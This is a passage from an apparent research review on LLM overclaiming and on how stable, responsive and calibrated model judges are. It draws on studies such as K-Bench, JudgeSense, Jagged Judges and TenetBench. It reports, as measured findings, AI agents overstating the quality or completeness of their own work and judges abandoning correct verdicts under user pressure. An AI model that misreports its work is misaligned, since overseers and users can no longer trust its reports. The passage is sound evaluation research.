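Their cut-off comes from the three-rung "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose researchers want to know why a chatbot refuses dangerous requests.

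| Rung | What the researchers do | What they may claim | What they may not claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Predict refusals from the activity in one layer of the network | Information about refusal can be read from this layer. | This layer computes the refusal. |
| Intervention | Change the activity and watch whether refusals change | Changing this activity alters refusals on the tested prompts. | This is the mechanism behind refusal. |
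| Counterfactual | Establish what would have happened on one particular prompt if the activity had been different | The change would have made the model refuse this prompt. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

Annotators gave each claim two ratings, one for what the method could establish and one for what the wording asserted. If the wording asserted more than the method could establish, they recorded a potential gap. Unlike the four-level scale, this procedure compares a claim with the research behind it, so it can catch an overclaim that is consistent throughout a paper.

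About half of the claims had a potential gap. Joshi and colleagues say "potential" because the result depends on how one reads ordinary verbs. For example, they treat "encodes" as a word that can carry a counterfactual meaning. If researchers showed that they could predict a sentence's tone from a layer's activity, and then wrote that the layer "encodes" tone, their claim would be two rungs above their evidence on that reading. But many specialists use the word to mean only that the information can be read from the layer, in which case the claim doesn't exceed the evidence.

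Five language models rated largely the same claims, but the share they judged to be overclaims varied from 34.4% to 63.4%. Agreement between the models, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.52 to 0.64 depending on the type of paper.

If both of these models rated all 186 claims, they flagged 64 and 118, so they disagreed about at least 54. Even if the strict model flagged every claim that the lenient one did, which would keep disagreement to that minimum, kappa for the two would be only 0.46. (Agreement among all five can be higher, since the other three fell in between.) Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how strict each model is, rather than from how it ranks the claims.

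Researchers could have reported that a third of interpretability claims overstate their evidence if they had run only the lenient model, or nearly two-thirds if they had run only the strict one. Each figure depends on the model's threshold as much as on the papers. To estimate the rate for the field, researchers would need people to label a sample of claims, so they could measure how often the model flags sound claims and misses overstated ones, and correct the total.

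A single model's counts may still be useful for comparing sets of papers. If the same model flags 30% of claims in one set and 50% in another, the second set probably contains more overclaims, provided the model is equally strict with both. It may not be if the sets use different vocabularies, as probing studies and intervention studies do. An editor can also review the flagged claims and decide each case.

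### Overclaims about work that an AI has done

AI agents now carry out analyses and describe what they did, and these descriptions can overstate the work. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models the same 178 requests, which scientists had sent to their company's research assistant, making 1,602 runs in total. Three model judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and Grok 4.5, examined every run. They could see the request, the final answer, a digest of the steps taken and the files the model produced.

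The judges scored each run and chose from 16 tags for problems. They were told to use the "overclaiming" tag when the answer "overstates quality, completeness, or certainty of what was done". This differs from most of the overstatements in the coffee example. An agent that says it checked every row of a spreadsheet after reading only the first hundred has overclaimed, even if its conclusion about the data is modest.

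Overclaiming was the most common tag, applied in 31.4% of the judges' assessments. For whole runs, the figure depends on how many judges must agree:

- at least one judge tagged 54.4% of runs;
- at least two tagged 26.9%;
- all three tagged 12.9%.

The chance-corrected agreement below is calculated from the published shares and is not a result from the paper. Subtracting each share from the one above it gives the number of judges who tagged each run.

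| Judges who applied the tag | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| None | 45.6% |
| One | 27.5% |
| Two | 14.0% |
| Three | 12.9% |

When none or all of the judges tag a run, every pair of judges agrees. That happened in 58.5% of runs. In the other 41.5%, one judge differed from the other two, so only one of the three possible pairs agreed. Chance agreement follows from the overall tagging rate of 31.4%:

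observed agreement = 58.5% + 41.5% / 3 = 72.3%

chance agreement = 0.314² + 0.686² = 56.9%

kappa = (72.3 − 56.9) / (100 − 56.9) = 0.36

The judges therefore agreed only slightly more often than chance. If one judge tagged a run, a second judge chosen at random would also tag it 56% of the time.

The form of the question may explain part of this disagreement. The judges could list any tags that applied, so a judge who left out "overclaiming" may not have considered whether the answer was honest. Asking each judge directly whether the answer overstated the work might produce better agreement. But the judges' numerical scores suggest that the form of the question isn't the only cause. On a scale from 0 to 10, their scores for honesty were within one point of each other in 65% of comparisons, compared with 91% for the quality of the writing. Judging honesty means working out what the agent did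 and comparing it with what it said, which is harder than seeing whether an answer is well organised.

No person scored any of the runs, so the three shares cannot be checked against human opinion. The 12.9% contains the cases that the judges found clearest. It is not a reliable estimate of the true rate, because three judges can share a blind spot, and requiring unanimity excludes every overclaim that even one of them missed. Brueckner and colleagues therefore publish all three figures.

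### Overstating a point and adding one

A claim can exceed its evidence by stating a point too strongly or by adding a point that the evidence doesn't contain. *Verifiable by Construction*, the study of clinical answers backed by word-for-word quotations, counted these faults separately. Fourteen models answered 222 questions using sections from four medical guidelines, and had to attach a short quotation to every clinical claim. A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, checked whether the quotations supported the whole claim and, if they did not, put the claim into one of four categories.

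- An unsupported addition is a detail that the quotation lacks. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose.
- Strength inflation makes a recommendation firmer, for instance by turning "should" into "must".
- Scope inflation applies a recommendation to more people, such as all patients instead of those with diabetes.
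- A causal upgrade presents an association as a cause.

The table combines the last three categories, all of which overstate a point that the quotation does make.

| Model | Claims with a valid quotation | Fully supported | Added a point | Overstated a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 527 | 405 (77%) | 98 (19%) | 24 (5%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 450 (74%) | 118 (19%) | 44 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 645 | 244 (38%) | 347 (54%) | 54 (8%) |
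| Kimi K3 | 647 | 219 (34%) | 387 (60%) | 41 (6%) |

Additions made up 87% of the faults across all fourteen models and account for most of the difference between the models. Claude Opus 5's claims were fully supported half as often as GPT-5.4's, but they overstated a point only slightly more often, so the gap in full support doesn't mean that Claude Opus 5 exaggerates far more. The table may understate exaggeration because it counts each faulty claim in only one category, even if the claim both adds a detail and inflates a recommendation.

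Long sentences explain some of the additions. More than half of Claude Opus 5's claims had 35 words or more, and a short quotation rarely supports everything in a sentence that long. The judge found 59% of Opus 5's claims under 25 words fully supported, compared with 28% of its longest claims. GPT-5.4 still did better than Opus 5 at every length.

The two faults need different remedies. A detail missing from the quotation may be elsewhere in the guideline, in which case a longer quotation would fix the problem. But if the guideline says that doctors may consider a drug and the claim says that they must prescribe it, the writer has to weaken the claim, because quoting more of the guideline won't help.

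To find out how many additions had a source, *Verifiable by Construction* had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search the guideline sections that each model had read. DeepSeek found a passage for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 partly supported claims with an addition. Counting these 316 as fully supported raises the share of all Claude Opus 5's claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1%, because a program confirmed that each passage appeared in the guideline but only DeepSeek decided that it contained the missing detail. If the 85.1% is roughly right, most of the additions are true to the guideline and exceed only the quotation beside them. A doctor who reads only the quotation still could not confirm them.

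### How well the clinical judge matched people

Two of the study's authors labelled 70 claims without knowing the judge's verdicts. The judge had rated 30 of the claims fully supported, 30 partly supported and 10 unsupported or contradicted. Kappa between the judge and the two authors was 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as the 0.85 between the two authors.

These figures are much better than those for K-Bench's overclaiming tag because the tasks differed. The clinical judge was given one sentence and its quotations, which usually fit in a short paragraph, and had to find any missing detail. K-Bench's judges had to reconstruct a whole run from a digest of its steps and the files it left. The clinical annotators had also designed the scheme, so outside doctors might have agreed with it less.

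When the annotators disagreed with the judge, they almost always rated the claim as better supported. Both accepted all 30 claims the judge called fully supported. Of the 30 it called partly supported, one annotator considered 4 fully supported and the other 5. The judge therefore seems slightly too strict. If the same proportions held for Claude Opus 5, its rate of full support would rise from 38% to about 47%, still far below GPT-5.4's. This correction is rough because the 70 claims came from several models, and 30 cases are too few to rule out a small error rate among the claims the judge accepted.

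The annotators checked the verdicts but not how the faults were categorized, and model judges agreed less on the categories. GPT-5-mini, the second judge, also attributed nearly nine-tenths of the faults to additions. But it found 196 cases of strength inflation and 166 of scope inflation, compared with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 293 and 115. The conclusion that most faults come from additions is safe, though the finer counts depend on the judge, much as they did for the interpretability papers.

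### Writing without overclaiming

A model that can find an overclaim in someone else's text may still write one itself, or accept one when it hasn't been asked to check. There is evidence of this for medical "spin", which is wording that makes a treatment seem more useful than a trial's results justify, for example by emphasising a favourable secondary result when the main result was negative.

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models abstracts of medical trials, with and without spin, and asked how beneficial the treatments were. Spin raised the models' ratings more than it had raised clinicians' ratings in earlier research. The models also repeated some of the spin in their plain-language summaries. They could generally recognise spin when asked about it, but they did not reliably use this ability when asked for a rating or a summary. Suitable prompts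 reduced the effect of spin.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for changes that broaden a conclusion, such as replacing "the treatment was effective in these patients" with "the treatment is effective", or turning a finding into a recommendation. Even when asked to be accurate, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although all ten are now out of date.

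In a direct comparison, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for models as for people. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as nearly five times more likely, which overstates the difference. If 20% of the human summaries contained one, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 would give a rate of about 55% for the models, which is less than three times as high.

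Their method has the same limit as the four-level scale, since it compares a summary with the wording of its source. A cautious author may write "was effective in these patients" about a trial large and varied enough to justify "is effective". A summary that used the broader wording would then go beyond the source but not beyond the evidence. Faithfulness to the source is still a sensible standard for summaries, because readers expect to learn what the paper concluded.

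K-Bench provides more recent evidence on writing, because it recorded how often the judges gave each model's answers the overclaiming tag.

| Model | Assessments with the overclaiming tag |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 27.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 27.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 34.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.2% |

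GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the three judges, and it scored its own runs more generously than other models' runs. Favouritism by this judge cannot explain the low rates at the top of the table. Each judge supplied a third of the assessments, so even if GPT-5.6 Sol had never tagged itself or Luna, the other two judges' average rates for those models would be 9.6% and 14.6%, still well below every other model.

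Claude Opus 5's rate of 32.6% is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored Claude Opus 5's runs 1.8 points lower than the other judges did, the largest such gap for any model. In the extreme case, one judge that tagged nearly every run could account for the entire rate. Gemini 3.6 Flash's 68.2% must have come from more than one judge, because even if one judge tagged every run, the other two must have tagged at least 52% on average.

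A low rate also does not always mean careful writing. Nemotron 3 Ultra has the third-lowest rate, but nearly two-thirds of its runs stopped early, and an unfinished answer has less text in which to overclaim. A model can serve as a judge of overclaiming and still overclaim in its own answers, as Grok 4.5 did in the opinion of the panel it belonged to.

Instructions can improve the writing somewhat. *Verifiable by Construction* repeated its experiment with a prompt that asked for a quotation supporting every point of the claim, instead of a short quotation. Among claims with a valid quotation, the share that was fully supported rose by 11.3 percentage points on average. Among all claims, that share rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4. The quotations also became about a quarter longer, so at least part of the gain came from quoting more text rather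 than from making more modest claims.

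## Whether verdicts hold when the evaluation is repeated or reworded

Model judges often differ in their verdicts on overclaims. A single judge may also change its verdict when the same request is repeated or reworded.

### Why a rewording test needs a repeat baseline

Suppose a judge checks 100 claims twice, the second time with a reworded instruction, and gives the same verdict on 85. If it also changes 10 verdicts when the instruction stays the same, its baseline agreement with itself is only 90%, so the rewording lowered agreement by 5 percentage points rather than 15.

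Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, build this correction into their measure:

loss from rewording = agreement on identical requests − agreement on reworded requests

The correction has a weakness, because a judge that answers partly at random has less agreement to lose. Suppose a judge never varies under a given wording and accepts 70 of 100 claims. A new wording makes it reject 40 of those 70 and changes no other verdict. The judge agrees with itself on 100% of identical requests and 60% of reworded ones, a loss of 40 points.

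The second judge accepts every claim with a probability of 70% under the first wording and 30% under the second. Two verdicts agree if both accept or both reject, so:

agreement on identical requests = 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

agreement on reworded requests = 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%

Its loss is only 16 points, although the rewording changed its acceptance rate just as much. A small loss therefore means little unless the judge also answers identical requests consistently.

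### How much rewording changes verdicts

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items from four existing datasets with human labels. They wrote five instructions for each task and gave the judge each item, unchanged, under two of them. For example, one pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", which both call for a yes or no answer.

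A rewording test is fair only if both instructions require the same judgement. A program checked that the instructions in each pair allow the same answers, give "yes" the same meaning, use the vocabulary of their task, and are not near-copies. No person or model independently judged whether the 40 pairs are equivalent. The team had models check the pairs, and they approved every one, but the team discounted this result because the models had consulted the program that generated the pairs.

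An earlier version of the benchmark counted some consistent verdicts as changed. "Yes" meant that a response was accurate under every instruction except one, which asked whether the response contained errors. A judge that answered correctly under both wordings therefore appeared to contradict itself. The apparent rate of changed verdicts was almost the same for every judge, which showed that the test was at fault.

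The table shows the average losses in the new version.

| Task | Items | Possible answers | Average loss from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 250 | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is factually correct | 250 | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 130 | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 250 | A or B | 3.4 points |

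Several judges came from the same companies and may share weaknesses, so the 25 results are not independent. After allowing for this, the team could show a loss of more than 2 points only for coherence and factual correctness. It considered 2 points the smallest loss that matters in practice, but chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

Coherence differs from the other tasks mostly because it is rated on a five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. A five-point scale records a move from 4 to 3 that a two-way verdict might miss. The missed change can be real, since a judge that goes from nearly certain of "yes" to barely in favour still answers "yes". Replacing a five-point overstatement score with "supported" or "unsupported" may therefore reduce the recorded changes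 without making the judge steadier.

Individual judges differed widely. These are some of the results for coherence:

| Judge | Agreement on identical requests | Agreement on reworded requests | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 66.8% | 33.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.8% | 79.2% | 20.6 points |
| Mistral Medium | 97.8% | 89.2% | 8.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | 6.2 points |
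| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% | 5.4 points |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has the smallest loss in the table but is the least reliable of the five judges. It changed a third of its ratings when the identical request was repeated, even at a temperature of zero. Llama 3 8B looks perfectly stable when tested only with identical requests, but rewording the request changed a third of its ratings.

Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret a loss if agreement on identical requests is below 90%. This rule excluded 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. Including the excluded judges would reduce the average loss for coherence from 18.1 points to 15.8.

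The software that runs a judge can also affect its consistency. The team tested Claude Haiku 4.5 again inside an agent program that sent it 50 items at a time and did not let them set the temperature. On coherence, agreement fell from 99.8% to 68.4% for identical requests and from 79.2% to 56.0% for reworded ones. The loss from rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, even though the judge had become less reliable on both kinds of request. A developer should therefore test a judge in the software that will run it.

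JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models, and none of its tasks involves judging whether evidence supports a claim. In the closest task, the model judges whether a statement is true without being given any evidence.

### Repetition, challenge and sustained pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested nine judges on 14 tasks. The tasks came from six datasets on harmful content, toxic language, machine-written text and answers to political questions. Each dataset appeared with a two-way verdict and with a scale from 1 to 5, and the political dataset had two sets of criteria. Three kinds of test followed the judge's first verdict:

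- In the mechanical tests, the judge received the same request ten times, or with a string of random characters that it was supposed to ignore, or with two opposing arguments in the reverse order.
- In the single-challenge tests, one message disputed the verdict.
- In the sustained tests, the objections continued for ten turns. Some came from a script, and others from a second model that responded to what the judge had said.

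When identical requests were repeated, the judges changed between 1.1% and 11.7% of their verdicts. Averaged over all the mechanical tests, they changed between 2% and 9%. After a single scripted objection, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 26%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%.

The next table compares identical repeats with sustained pressure, averaged over its six forms.

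| Judge | Verdicts changed on identical requests | Verdicts changed under sustained pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.1% | 49% |
| Grok-4.1 | 3.1% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 4.6% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.4% | 30% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 11.7% | 19% |

The judges that were most consistent on identical requests tended to change their verdicts more often when someone kept objecting. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never changed a verdict when a request was repeated, but changed about half after repeated objections. The three judges that changed the fewest verdicts after objections, Grok-4.1 Reasoning and the two Gemini models, were also the only three set to reason before answering. Reasoning may have helped, since Grok-4.1 changed 35% of its verdicts without it and 19% with it,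 but three models from two companies are too few to be sure.

Repeating a request is more useful for finding which verdicts are likely to change. Verdicts that varied across identical requests were more likely to change under pressure, with an average correlation of 0.42. Disagreement among the nine judges' first verdicts predicted these changes better, with a correlation of 0.59. In one dataset, verdicts also changed more often on items that human annotators had disagreed on. Much of the instability seems to come from borderline cases.

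In the paper, a second model changed between 62% and 91% of verdicts, depending on the task. These figures count a verdict as changed if the model changed it in at least one of three separate conversations. In a single conversation, the rate was about half.

To see whether changed verdicts corrected mistakes, *Jagged Judges* compared them with reference labels, which five of the datasets have. Depending on the kind of scripted pressure, 56% to 63% of the changes moved away from the label. When a second model wrote the objections, that figure was 70%. If 30 of 100 verdicts change and 60% of those changes are for the worse, 18 verdicts become wrong and 12 become correct, so accuracy falls by 6 percentage points.

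However, pressure may have changed wrong verdicts as easily as correct ones, or more easily. If a judge starts with 80 correct verdicts out of 100, 80% of random changes would make a correct verdict wrong. In the example above, such a judge would have changed 18 of its 80 correct verdicts (23%) and 12 of its 20 wrong ones (60%). Its accuracy would have fallen even though the objections changed a larger share of its wrong verdicts.

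The researchers also tested 60 combinations of dataset, scale and type of pressure separately, and found significantly more corrections than new errors in only three. They conclude that pressure made judges less accurate in all the others. That conclusion goes beyond what the test shows, because pressure may have had no real effect where there was no significant gain.

Other features of the study limit how far its rates apply. The researchers mostly chose difficult items, and the rate at which scripted pressure changed verdicts was 5 to 13 percentage points lower on an unfiltered sample from one dataset. They did not test people with the same objections, and none of the tasks involved judging whether evidence supports a claim. Many judges also give a single verdict and never receive an objection, so the mechanical tests are the relevant ones for them.

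The two studies' results on rating scales seem to conflict, probably mainly because they count changes differently. JudgeSense counts any difference in rating as a change, and it found that ratings from 1 to 5 were the least stable answers. *Jagged Judges* ignores moves of one point, and it found that two-way verdicts changed more often than ratings.

### The same verdict with faulty quotations

*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) used a judge based on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, to decide whether AI assistants' answers conflict with professional codes of ethics, including those of Russian notaries and auditors. The judge read one clause of a code, a description of the situation, the request and the assistant's answer. If it found a violation, it also had to quote the offending passage from the answer. This task is closer to judging whether evidence supports a claim than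 the tasks in the other two studies are, because the judge must apply a text given in the prompt.

The team ran the judge three times on 300 answers that it had previously found in violation. The three runs agreed with each other on every answer and matched the original verdict on 298. With 300 cases, the true rate of disagreement between two runs could still be as high as about 1.3%. Because the sample included only answers originally judged violations, it provides little evidence about whether "no violation" verdicts are stable.

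Other judges that apply written rules have been less consistent. Anichkov and colleagues cite work by Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) in which verdicts from identical runs differed in 0.7% to 6.8% of pairs. Moving a policy's exceptions to a section at the top, without changing their content, changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline.

The quotations were less reliable than the verdicts. Anichkov and colleagues searched for the passages quoted to support 1,343 violation verdicts, all on clauses that prohibit something.

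| Result of the search | Verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contains the passage word for word | 837 | 62.3% |
| The words match once formatting symbols are ignored | 288 | 21.4% |
| The answer contains a longer or differently ordered version | 133 | 9.9% |
| The answer does not contain the passage | 85 | 6.3% |

A program that looks for an exact match would confirm the quotation in 62.3% of verdicts. This understates how well the judge quotes, because most of the failures came from details such as missing symbols for bold text. Ignoring the formatting but requiring the exact words gives 83.8%. Adding the second and third rows to the first gives 93.7%, the share of verdicts for which a reader could find the passage in some form. That figure is generous, since a shortened quotation can leave out a "not" or an important condition.

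The judge missed the team's preset target of 95% even on the generous count. In about one case in 16, the passage it offered as evidence was not in the answer at all. The verdict may still have been right in those cases, but a reader could not check it from the quotation. Even a passage that is in the answer may not justify the verdict, and Dey and Collomosse tried to measure whether it does with an entailment classifier. The team compared only the verdicts across the three repeated runs, so the results do not show whether the judge would have quoted the same passages again.

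### A judge that ignores the evidence

A judge can also be stable because it pays no attention to the evidence. Suppose a judge knows that the tablet in the two headache studies is ibuprofen, and accepts any conclusion that it believes. Its verdicts on the two studies, under two wordings of the instruction, would be:

| | "Does the study support the conclusion?" | "Is the conclusion justified by the study?" |
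|---|---|---|
| 200 adults, with a comparison group | Supported | Supported |
| 20 adults, no comparison group | Supported | Supported |

Comparing the verdicts in each row tests stability, and this judge scores 100%. It would also score 100% if the same request were repeated, and a judge that favors the conclusion this strongly might also keep its verdict after every objection. Comparing the verdicts in each column tests responsiveness, which the judge fails because both verdicts in the bottom row should be "unsupported". More rewordings would only add columns of "supported", so the tester has to change the study to expose the problem.

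Responsiveness is harder to test than stability because the tester has to know which verdict the new evidence calls for. For example, a second sound trial with the same result should leave a verdict of "supported" unchanged. The test also needs a baseline for how often verdicts change when the same evidence is judged again, because a judge that chose between "supported" and "unsupported" by tossing a coin would change about half of its verdicts whether or not the evidence changed.

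Anichkov and colleagues ran such a test on the same 300 answers, where the baseline was zero changes. They replaced the clause that the judge had applied with one from another profession's code, which should not apply to the answer. The judge changed its verdict to "no violation" in 274 cases (91.3%). With a different clause from the same code, it did so in 206 cases (68.7%). The lower figure is not necessarily a fault, because some of the substitute clauses from the same code still applied to the answer. The team read 30 substitutions of each kind and found that the new clause applied in 9 of those from the same code and in none of those from other professions.

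The judge's verdict therefore depended on the clause in most cases. But a rule for another profession is easy to dismiss as irrelevant, as is a study of diabetes cited as evidence about headaches. Judging overclaims requires finer distinctions, such as between two versions of a study that differ only in whether there was a comparison group. The SciClaimEval pairs test such distinctions, and models often gave both versions in a pair the same label.

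Two notes in the *TenetBench* judge's prompt also affected its verdicts when they should not have. The notes explained how the request had been designed to conflict with the clause, and they partly served as a hint. Removing them shifted a net 6% of 700 verdicts towards "no violation", while repeating the original prompt shifted none.

### Measuring both properties together

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) measured stability and responsiveness in the same experiment. GPT-4.1-mini and an older model that Dixon calls GPT-4.0-mini read evidence about artificial cases, each with three possible states whose correct probabilities were known exactly. Dixon recorded the probability that a model assigned to each permitted answer, then converted these probabilities into estimates using a formula fitted to other cases.

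| Change to the prompt | Should the estimate change? | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.0-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | No | Equivalent in 93.8% of tests | Equivalent in 100% |
| Evidence moved ahead of the definitions | No | Equivalent in 70.8% | Equivalent in 81.3% |
| Evidence removed | Yes | Error rose by 0.173 | Error rose by 0.200 |
| Evidence contradicted | Yes | Moved the right way in 95.8% | Moved the right way in 100% |

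"Equivalent" means that the estimate stayed within a margin Dixon set in advance. The error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the estimated and correct probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical. The error averaged about 0.04 on a separate set of cases with all the evidence present, so removing evidence made the estimates much worse.

Adding contradictory evidence is the most direct test of responsiveness because it shows whether the estimate moved and whether it moved in the right direction. Both models reacted more than three times as strongly to contradictory evidence as to an irrelevant administrative sentence. Contradictory evidence shifted an average of 17 percentage points of probability between GPT-4.1-mini's possible answers, compared with 5 points for the irrelevant sentence. For GPT-4.0-mini, the shifts were 26 and 7 points.

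Moving the evidence was more disruptive than paraphrasing, though neither changed the information. This may help explain some of the losses in JudgeSense, whose paired instructions sometimes differ in order as well as wording. In one pair for the relevance task, the search query starts nearly halfway through one instruction and near the beginning of the other. A tester should change order and wording separately to find out which matters.

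Dixon's experiment was small, with 24 cases for most of the changes and 12 for contradictory evidence, and newer models may behave differently. It also measured probabilities, which can shift even when the most probable label stays the same. If removing the comparison group from a trial lowered a judge's probability of "supported" from 95% to 60%, someone who saw only the label would think the judge had ignored the change.

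## Whether a stable verdict is a calibrated one

People who use model judges often run the same check several times and treat agreement between the runs as confidence. If nine runs in ten return "supported", they treat the verdict as about 90% certain. This is justified only if verdicts with that much agreement are right about 90% of the time, which repeating the check cannot show.

### Measuring calibration

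Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

Here *N* is the number of verdicts and *n_b* is the number in bin *b*. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each verdict, *p_i*, and the result, *y_i*, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong:

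Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p_i* − *y_i*)²

For both measures, 0 is the best score. Suppose a judge returns 100 verdicts. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 48 (80%) right. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 (60%) right.

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06

Brier score = (48 × 0.1² + 12 × 0.9² + 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.198

If the judge gave every verdict 72% confidence, which is its overall accuracy, its ECE would fall to 0. But users could no longer use confidence to tell safer verdicts from riskier ones. The Brier score would rise slightly, to 0.202, because it also depends on how well confidence separates the two.

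Real results show the same trade-off. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) scored claims in GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions by how often they recurred when the model answered again, and adjusted the scores using questions with known answers. The scores were well calibrated, with an ECE of only 0.006, but did little to separate right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.623. The probability that GPT-4o assigned to its own answer was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.090, but separated them better, with an AUROC of 0.765.

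On questions about common misconceptions, the method's expected calibration error for GPT-4o was 0.412. Abbasli and colleagues attribute this to repeated answers that agreed on false claims. However, the confidence scores behind that figure came entirely from GPT-4o's ratings of its own claims, not from agreement between answers, so the result is not evidence about stability.

### Why neither property implies the other

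Suppose one judge always returns "supported" with full confidence and is correct on 60% of claims. A second judge returns "supported" in 7 of 10 runs on every claim, and 70% of its claims are supported. Its user takes the majority verdict and treats the 70% agreement as the confidence in that verdict.

| | Always says "supported" | Says "supported" in 7 of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "supported" | 100% | 70% |
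| Claims that are supported | 60% | 70% |
| Agreement between two identical requests | 100% | 58% |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Neither stability nor calibration guarantees the other. The first judge is perfectly stable but badly calibrated. The second is perfectly calibrated, although two of its runs agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

The first judge could also become calibrated by lowering its confidence to 60%, without changing any verdict. Neither judge would then help much in finding overclaims, because neither distinguishes one claim from another.

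These examples settle only the logical point. Stable verdicts might still be right more often than unstable ones in practice, and researchers have to measure the difference.

### What averaging removes

A judge's error on a claim has two parts. One varies from run to run, and the other, called bias, remains in the judge's average over many runs. If the runs are independent, averaging *K* of them affects only the first part:

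expected squared error = bias² + variance / *K*

Suppose a claim deserves an overstatement score of 0.8, but a judge's scores average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected squared error is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 for one run and 0.09 + 0.0025 = 0.0925 for the average of 16 runs. More runs cannot reduce this error below 0.09, because the average converges on 0.5 instead of 0.8.

Voting has the same limit, because it reduces only the errors that a judge makes in fewer than half of its runs. If a judge wrongly accepts a particular overclaim in 30% of runs, a majority vote over 15 runs lowers that error rate to 5%. If the judge wrongly accepts it in 70% of runs, voting raises the error rate to 95%.

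Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, measured how much averaging helps with a different kind of judgement. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of attempts at computer tasks, in which one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed. A single evaluation gave the successful attempt the higher score in 74.7% of pairs. Averaging 16 evaluations raised this to 77.5%, which removed about a ninth of the errors. Later repeats helped less than early ones, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to biases that the runs share on harder examples.

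Averaging can help more when a judge gives coarse scores. For one pair of attempts, the team asked for scores from 1 to 5 and repeated the evaluation 100 times. The attempts tied 88 times, and the successful one scored higher the other 12 times. A single run would probably have been a tie, but the successful attempt has the higher average across all 100.

### Stable answers are usually right, but most errors are stable

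Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 financial questions from each of four sets. Three sets were multiple-choice questions from professional exams. The fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from figures in supplied financial tables.

The team changed each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, translating it or adding irrelevant text, and made three versions for each kind of change. A model's original answer and its answers to the three versions then received a consistency score from 0 to 1. Most of the study therefore measures stability under rewording rather than under identical repeats. Counting scores of 0.8 or more as stable gives these results:

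| | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Unstable | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

The paper does not give error rates, but they can be calculated from its counts. Unstable answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as stable ones. Stable answers still accounted for 1,213 of the 2,014 errors (60%), because there were almost nine times as many of them.

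Keeping only the stable answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but it would discard 1,577 right answers along with 801 wrong ones, and most of the errors would remain. It is therefore reasonable to check the unstable answers first, but stability is a poor reason to leave an answer unchecked.

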